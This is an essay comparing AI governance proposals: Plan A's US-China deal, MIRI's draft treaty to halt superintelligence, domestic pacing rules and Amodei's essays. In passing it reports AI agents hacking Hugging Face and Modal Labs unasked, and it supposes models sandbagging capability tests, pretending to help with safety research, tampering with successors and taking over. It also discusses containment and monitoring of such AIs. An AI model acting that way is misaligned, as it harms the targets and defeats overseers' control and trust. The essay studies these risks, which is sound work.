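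Plan A describes a scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. According to a reply defending the plan in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that each leading company had before the deal, even if the smugglers had prepared well in advance. This estimate is consistent with the other figures. If a leading company has 15 percent of the world's compute, a thirtieth of that is 0.5 percent, or a third of what Astral Codex Ten expects to go missing worldwide.

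Astral Codex Ten reports that a secret project would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that the deal is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo argues more generally that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant companies could do it in months, so having no deal would be even more alarming. That argument is a good reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't show that Plan A's version would hold.

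A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that Plan A might fail because it restricts what people do with giant data centres but leaves them free to look for better algorithms. Somebody may discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Even without a dramatic discovery, steady progress would help a secret project. A project with a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had in 2029 would make up the difference once algorithms were 30 times as efficient. This would take about three years if efficiency tripled every year, and about five if it doubled. For the difference to last until 2040, efficiency could grow by no more than about 36 percent a year. After catching up, the secret project would be roughly where the leading companies were when they were a year from superintelligence.

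Total research transparency makes this worse, because it hands the secret project everybody else's methods. The plan's defenders have some answers:

- The deal slows research on algorithms as well as limiting what companies may train, so efficiency should improve more slowly than it does today.
- A secret project could copy published methods, but monitoring should stop it from using the legal expert-level AIs as researchers.
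- If governments suspected a secret project, they could let the public projects speed up to stay ahead, though Kokotajlo admits that this would also speed up anyone copying them.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on academic hardware, and that keeping this from ever happening might take measures that look authoritarian. The deal therefore has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. A decade would be fairly comfortable if algorithms improve slowly, but even five years could be too long if they improve rapidly.

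### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, the US and China would each be able to destroy the other's new data centres. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It is supposed to return both countries to roughly the compute they had in 2029.

They suggest two ways of doing this, and Kokotajlo would use both. The first is a kill switch. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the US. The second addresses the worry that somebody could hack a kill switch. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, which borders the US. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize its rival's data centres, and the staff would presumably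 destroy the chips before the troops arrived, which would eliminate the compute without missile strikes on places like Northern Virginia.

Canadians might well object to hosting Chinese data centres that could become a military target. In that case, Kokotajlo would find another country, such as Mongolia, which he says has almost no AI industry and might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and a say in how AI develops. But a host country could seize or destroy the chips itself, so the great powers would have to agree on which countries to trust with that power.

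The threat to destroy a rival's compute is less convincing than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating. But a government that catches its rival breaking an AI deal still has a booming economy, and if it destroys the rival's compute, it will lose its own in return. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has pointed out that such a government may prefer to do nothing.

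The threat could weaken as the economy comes to depend on AI. Let H be the harm that a government expects if its rival's project goes wrong, p the probability that it will, and C the cost of losing its own new data centres. Destroying the rival's compute is worthwhile only if p × H > C, or p > C / H. Suppose that in 2031, when AI is still a fairly small part of the economy, C is a twentieth of H. The government will then act if it thinks the risk is above 5 percent. By 2036, when most people live on income from AI, C might be two fifths of H. That would raise the threshold to 40 percent, so the rival could take a 35 percent risk of catastrophe and still expect the government not to act.

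Kokotajlo says the high cost is deliberate, because he doesn't want governments destroying each other's compute over a tariff. He accepts that an American president could one day approve a rush to superintelligence on the basis of a plausible safety case, and that other countries might not dare to respond. He argues that they would hold back only if they thought things would probably be fine, and that by then everyone would have had several more years to study the problem. But a government that thinks the danger is considerable may also hold back because acting would ruin it. His greatest fear is that regulators will wrongly approve a dangerous AI, and a kill switch doesn't help if people don't know they need to use it.

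Even if both sides carried out the threat, published knowledge would survive. After a collapse in 2036, developers would have the same compute as in 2029, but they would know how to build expert-level AI. They would also know more about safety, which is why Kokotajlo expects the world to be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. Whether he's right depends on whether safety or capabilities research had advanced further.

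In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the plan to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with wooden structures to help them study the fire. He would do the reverse, limiting new data centres and allowing more freedom to improve software. If that deal broke down, developers would still need years to build the extra compute.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version for three reasons. First, nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Second, new kinds of AI are more likely to break safety methods than extra copies of a familiar kind. Third, plentiful compute makes more safety methods practical, since one that needs ten times as much compute can be used if compute will grow tenfold in a year or two. These are good reasons if governments would destroy the new data centres. If they probably wouldn't, Davidson's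 version looks safer, because it doesn't depend on anyone following through on a threat to destroy such valuable hardware.

### The growth figures

Plan A's economy grows far faster than any large country's ever has. Annual growth reaches about 85 percent in 2032 or 2033. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, the same growth would take about 180 years. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

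An AI that can do everything an expert can is in effect an extra worker, and the number of these workers grows as fast as factories can make chips and, later, robots. Kokotajlo expects that number to double once or twice a year. If AI workers start by doing 1 percent as much work as humans, they catch up after six to seven doublings, which takes just over three years at two doublings a year. From then on, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate as the AI workforce.

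Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the economic argument is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. An economy also needs things that extra workers can't quickly supply. If a fifth of the time it takes to build a factory goes on permits and settling concrete, unlimited labour makes the job at most five times as fast. Mines, power lines and medical trials have delays of their own. Robots would shorten some, perhaps most, of these delays, but the forecast holds only if nearly all of them shrink at once.

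Some of the dollar figures are also hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten says the citizen's dividend paid to each American rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. Even if output doubled each year, it would only quadruple over that period, so the dividend's share of output would have to grow 16-fold, unless the figures, which the scenario ties to compute, measure something other than ordinary buying power.

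Other critics think the growth would happen and would be frightening to live through. The governments in the scenario partly agree. They limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits, which also pays for the dividend. They also have a military reason to limit growth. If America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow ninefold within a decade.

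The main argument for the deal is safety, so slower growth wouldn't undermine it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and the promise of abundance is mostly meant to win over people who would otherwise oppose any slowdown. With ordinary growth, the dividend would be far smaller, so each government would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, but also less to lose by destroying the compute, which would make the threat that enforces the deal more believable.

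### Whether China and the US would sign

Kokotajlo doubts that China would accept Plan A today. He says its leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and believe their position will improve with time. He can imagine them changing their minds after a series of alarming incidents, like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for the answers. He thinks they might also do so if they realised that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives, since they would then have good reason to prefer a shared slowdown to a race they expect to lose.

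But that also gives the US a reason to refuse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China with American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo himself guesses that the US is less likely than China to want a deal, because the leader in a race is always tempted to carry on.

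He replies that the US would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and that negotiators could adjust the terms until both sides were satisfied. He also says that China is probably stealing most of the algorithms already, so the US would lose little by publishing them. That may reassure the US, but it weakens the case for China to sign, because China has no need to make concessions for algorithms it already gets. China can't end the American race for superintelligence by spying, so an end to that race is probably the main thing it would gain from the deal.

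Americans might also want that race to end for reasons unrelated to China. Kokotajlo points out that very few people could hope to control the first superintelligence. Everyone else, including most soldiers, officials and AI company employees, has reason to fear whoever does. He now wishes the scenario had begun with the US regulating its own companies, partly because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already done so.

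## A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

Plan A lets AI become as capable as the best human experts before development stops, whereas MIRI would stop it much sooner, and possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, restricts research that makes AI more capable and, as a last resort, attacks data centres that break the rules. People could keep using existing AI.

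MIRI's researchers don't expect anyone to sign this soon. They want governments to have a text ready if world leaders become alarmed.

### The limits on training

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, known as FLOP.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone may go ahead without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
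| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that limit by accident. The limit of 10²⁴ is low by the standards of commercial AI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train either again from scratch. Officials could allow exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, among other uses.

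Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because training methods improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The separate limit for existing models is meant to stop people from substantially improving the many models that anyone can already download. It looks hard to enforce, because a cluster of 16 H100s doesn't have to be registered and would reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks at the speed MIRI assumes.

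### Registering the chips

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

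The methods for tracing chips are much the same as in Plan A. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 anyway, because 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Large data centres, by contrast, are easy to find, but their operators can break the rules very quickly. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. An operator could therefore serve customers legally in the morning and complete a forbidden training run in the afternoon. Occasional visits would miss this, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and limits on how fast chips exchange data. Owners must switch off chips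 if inspectors can't tell what they are being used for.

### Restricting research

Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves. In a shorter version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. To give the same protection, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three, so inspectors would soon have to check home computers.

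A single discovery can also bring as much progress as several ordinary years of research. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered small clusters, and on designing or making better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Each government would police its own researchers. American and Chinese officials would also interview people who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

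MIRI puts the number of researchers at the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Restricting research has a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. However, nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government programme, whereas knowledge of AI is already spread across private companies and published papers. Scher and colleagues concede that developing a different kind of AI might take only a few people and ordinary hardware. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, and the limits on chips depend on it.

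### Who decides, and what happens to cheats

An Executive Council governs the treaty. At first its only members are the US and China, and it acts only when they agree. A technical body handles daily business, and in an emergency its director can change the limits for 30 days without the council's approval.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other countries therefore have to join as well. To encourage them, the draft treaty normally lets members buy AI chips from each other, while non-members normally can't buy any.

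A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the US could each veto inspections on their own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. If one of them used its veto, the other members would still have the permanent monitoring of declared sites, their own spies and the threat of force.

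Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act against it, whether or not the offender had signed. It would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing the chips or bombing the data centre. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't annex territory. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The US or China also seems much more likely to bomb a data centre in a small country than one in the other's territory.

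The treaty would give two governments enormous power over everybody else's computing. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good argument against racing, but it is less persuasive against Plan A, which would also stop the race while leaving many companies at the frontier.

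### Plan S

*AI 2040* considers a similar halt, called Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A. Under Plan S, the US and China shut down frontier AI development indefinitely. They also ban research on better algorithms, which becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. AI progress slows at least tenfold.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S because it is simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong. Regulators wouldn't have to keep deciding how much more capable AI could safely become. But the project's forecasters think the deal would plausibly collapse within a decade. By then the world might be better prepared, or it might be at war, or have a large stock of chips ready for a sudden burst of training. AI companies would also fight the plan from the beginning. If the halt held, governments would eventually have to decide what to do next, and the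 forecasters suspect they would need something like Plan A.

Supporters of a halt can reply that if careful development is going to follow anyway, it may as well follow decades of study. Both plans need an agreement between the US and China, a register of chips, and inspectors in data centres. They differ mainly over what to do once the race has stopped.

MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent. The conditions it suggests for ending the halt include a safety field with years of success behind it, established agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. If that last condition meant a single project for the whole world, the treaty would only have postponed the question of who controls it.

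### How long a halt could last

Astral Codex Ten uses two nuclear agreements to argue against a very long delay. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last one, New START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.

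Both agreements failed for political reasons, not because inspection was technically impossible. New START failed because of a wider conflict. The US left the Iran deal in 2018 after a change of president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. An AI treaty would face both dangers. The most likely conflict between the US and China is over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

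If a treaty has the same chance, h, of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the halt gets longer.

| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |

If a treaty had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would last about 33 years on average, roughly as long as the START treaties lasted in total. Even a treaty that durable would probably collapse before the end of a 30-year halt, though it would have a good chance of lasting the decade that Plan A needs.

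This is a strong argument against relying on a 30-year halt, but a weaker one against trying for it. A halt that collapsed after ten years would still have delayed the work by ten years. If MIRI's treaty collapsed, the best models would also be about as capable as when it began, whereas developers would already have expert-level AI if Plan A collapsed in its later years.

Chips complicate the treaty, as they do Plan A, because MIRI would let factories keep making them, though the draft allows the council to cap production. Scher and colleagues also discuss dismantling the existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. It would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be a minor competitor under Plan A, but it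 might lead the world if everyone else had given up their chips.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 members. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea, a former member, built them too. The world has so far survived these four exceptions, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

If governments share MIRI's view of the danger, a treaty to stop superintelligence has one advantage over a nuclear treaty, because a country that cheats successfully also endangers itself. But governments might stop believing this after 15 years without incident, especially if they thought their own scientists had found a safe method.

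Delay has another drawback. Astral Codex Ten points out that the danger from AI should fall as safety research advances, but the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that advanced AI might reduce. It would therefore accept a delay of decades but not centuries.

### Safety research while capabilities are frozen

Plan A's supporters want better AI partly so that it can do the safety research. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which billions of AIs, each about as able as a top human genius, put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. Developers wouldn't have to trust these AIs at first. They would keep them in data centres whose outside connections were so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and would have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The early work would go into making the AIs trustworthy enough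 for harder research.

Scher and colleagues call it "an irresponsible gamble" to depend on this kind of automation. An early AI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and one strong enough may already be too dangerous to use. The AI might also refuse to help, or only pretend to. The disagreement is about whether there is a range of ability in between, where an AI is clever enough to make major discoveries but people can still contain it and check its work. Nobody has shown that this range is wide, or that it doesn't exist.

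The early years of a halt would probably be productive, because human researchers would have plenty to do. For example, they can't yet explain why a model made a particular choice, and they could study this in existing models. The draft also lets officials approve safety tests that exceed the training limits.

The later years are harder to justify. MIRI expects much tougher problems to appear only in more capable AI, and researchers can't test their solutions on systems that nobody is allowed to build. MIRI would answer that building such systems to learn from them could kill everyone. That is a serious concern, but the halt could still end with methods that nobody has tested on the problems they are meant to solve. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a pause of, for example, five years might reduce the risk substantially, although they worry that it wouldn't be enough.

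### Which rules are easier to enforce

A fixed limit on training leaves less room for dispute than a limit on ability. Scher and colleagues compare their training limit to a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under Plan A, regulators in several countries would have to judge whether each new method or dataset brought AI too close to the agreed limit on ability, and a lenient regulator could let its companies gradually exceed it. Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

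Plan A's research rules are easier to enforce because they mostly let people investigate and publish, whereas MIRI's inspectors would have to find people working on forbidden ideas in private.

MIRI's rules have probably become harder to enforce since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote then that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Under a treaty signed today, inspectors might have to monitor what customers ask existing models to do, which would be much more intrusive and would restrict the "continued use" that the treaty promises.

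### Trading chips for regulation

A softer treaty would regulate advanced AI instead of halting it. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards and write them into national law. An international agency would certify countries whose laws met the standards and whose regulators enforced them. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to certified countries.

The model for such a treaty is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Countries without nuclear weapons can get nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accept its safeguards. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, which shows that permanent international inspection is possible on a large scale.

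This design would be easier to negotiate than a halt. It rewards countries for joining and leaves them to regulate their own companies. The supply of chips is also unusually easy to control, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

But the threat to withhold chips works best on the countries that matter least to the race. The US designs most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own supply chain, so an agency would have little leverage over either. A country that lost its certificate would also keep the chips it had already bought, unless the sellers could disable them remotely. And certification would do nothing to stop superintelligence unless the standards set a limit, which governments would still have to negotiate.

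The IAEA's record is mixed. Intelligence from member states helped it investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, but the agency couldn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. An agency like this seems well suited to raising ordinary safety standards, where a few failures are tolerable. For the halt MIRI wants, it could be at most a first step. MIRI does favour a gradual approach, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments.

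### What governments have agreed

The US and China have agreed to talk, but none of their reported commitments limits training, requires chips to be registered or allows inspections. They held their first AI dialogue just before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

The written commitments date from that visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name is misleading, because the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence"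 as a term for AI in general.

These announcements do not amount to a treaty, but an incident channel could help prepare for one. MIRI's draft treaty gives a government accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Those deadlines would be difficult to meet without officials who already knew whom to call.

The November talks in Shenzhen produced mostly remarks. On 19 November Donald Trump said that the US opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military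 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a firm promise on this point would restrict how armies use AI without limiting the capability of the systems that companies build.

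On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Neither his call nor the Paris Call, a declaration some countries and companies had signed earlier that month, is binding. Only governments can negotiate the framework he wants, and Trump had rejected global rules on 19 November.

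## Pacing rules that one country could adopt first

The US could slow its own AI companies without a treaty or anybody else's agreement. In July 2026, many of those companies' employees asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to start preparing for a slowdown. Pacing means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signers when it came out on 28 July. They worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed.

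Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. People could therefore sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

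A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

### A pause or minimum compute shares

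In early August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four possible rules for American companies. The project's staff spent less than a week on the rules and call them tentative. They suggest starting with the simplest rule and moving to harder ones, adopting only one of the middle two.

The simplest rule is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Frontier training would stop at whatever stage takeoff had reached when the pause began. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training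 resume.

The second rule would let companies train on a small share of their compute. Each would have to use at least, say, 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety research also produces some insights that improve capabilities, and the project's forecast treats these as equivalent to another 5 percent.

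Auditors with nearly the same access as employees would check how each company used its compute. For the safety share, they would only have to check that the company had published the results and most of the code. They wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be very difficult because most research mixes safety and capabilities. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would have to publish that work too, so its rivals would benefit without using any of their own compute.

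A company that must publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which makes the results less relevant to its real models. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once auditors had learned what companies should be allowed to keep secret.

A company could get around the rule by routing its own research through a customer. An outside firm might buy the company's AI output, filter and grade it, and sell it back as training data. All the computing would officially count as inference for a customer. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both practices and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce the bans.

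A percentage limit also restricts a company less as its compute grows. A company that increased its compute tenfold could use as much for capabilities under a 10 percent limit as it previously had in total. The government would therefore have to test how capable models were becoming and adjust the shares. That would give companies a reason to train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI review the company's research records.

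Fixed shares add most of their extra time early in takeoff. Suppose that at full speed the first half of takeoff takes 15 months and the second half takes three, and that the rule makes all research four times slower. The first half then takes 60 months and the second takes 12, so 45 of the 54 extra months come in the first half. The AI Futures Project would prefer to add most of the time later, because the later stages are more dangerous and because more capable AIs could by then be helping with safety research.

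### A waiting period before AI can help build AI

Under the third rule, only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier could help with AI research. The rule barely slows research while AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. When AI improves quickly, a model that old is far behind, and researchers lose most of the help that the newest models could give. The rule therefore slows the later stages of takeoff more than minimum compute shares do, and the early stages less. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to make little difference.

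Another advantage is that the public would probably get to use each model before the company could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself, as Agent-4 does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a new model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Companies would want exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, and could then label ordinary research as exempt. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if companies abused them. Alternatively, it would combine this rule with a minimum share of each company's compute for published safety research, and ban safety research on the rest.

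### A ceiling on risk

These three rules slow companies down whether or not that makes them safer. The fourth rule would limit the risk directly. Several independent organisations would get access to each frontier company and estimate the chance that its activities over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

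If the estimates were good, this rule would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, which would probably be late in takeoff. It would also reward other precautions. A company could lower its estimate by choosing a less efficient AI that reasons in readable English, or by withdrawing a model that it caught tampering with the next one.

The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example in which takeoff at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of takeover. The assessors believe regulation could reduce this risk to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

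If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover within n months is 1 − 0.99³ⁿ. The last column shows the limit that would keep the total at 40 percent.

| Length of takeoff | Total risk with three companies at 1% a month | Monthly limit per company for a total of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 1.4% |
| 17 months | 40% | 1.0% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.7% |
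| 36 months | 66% | 0.5% |

A monthly limit on risk doesn't limit the total risk. If regulation stretched an 18-month takeoff to 30 months and every company stayed at 1 percent a month, the total would be about 60 percent, which is 20 points above the intended 40 and only 15 points below the risk of going at full speed. The total also rises with the number of companies. With five instead of three, it would be 57 percent after 17 months.

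Regulators could avoid this by setting the total risk first, then dividing it among the companies and over the months they expect takeoff to last. They would have to lower the monthly limit whenever takeoff seemed likely to last longer than expected or another company reached the frontier. Companies might stay well below their limit in quiet months. Their risks may also overlap because they use similar methods, which would make the total lower than the table suggests.

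Even the intended figure of one percent a month is very high. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the catastrophe could be human extinction.

The rule also depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. If the real risk were twice what assessors thought, three companies each assessed at 1 percent a month would reach a combined takeover risk of 64 percent after 17 months. Companies would press for low estimates, and assessors would have no earlier AI takeovers to cite in defence of high ones. METR, a nonprofit that already assesses AI companies' risks, didn't give numerical estimates in the report that the AI Futures Project cites. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes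 irreversible. One suggestion is when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centres.

### When to begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin once AI can fully automate coding, which its staff's median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some of the staff clearly favour starting strict pacing now, while others expect little or no benefit from doing so. Starting early would mostly lengthen the period before coding is automated, and might leave less time to spare during takeoff. But if a government waits, people may disagree about whether AI has reached the milestone, or the government may change its mind by then. All of the staff support trying out moderate rules immediately, beginning with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

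### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to slow down. Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Two things convinced him that this had changed. First, AI was helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

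He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, getting democracies to agree on safety standards and speed limits, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for American legislation. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

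- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training and internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
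- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve future models.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In *AI*, Parekh (2026) explains that the last principle would stop companies from training or deploying more capable models unless safety and security improve to match.

The waiting period is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's third rule. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors.

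Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, so a 14-day wait per generation would add 84 days. By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, and a nine-month wait per generation would add four and a half years. These are upper limits, because a company could continue its work with older models and human researchers while it waited.

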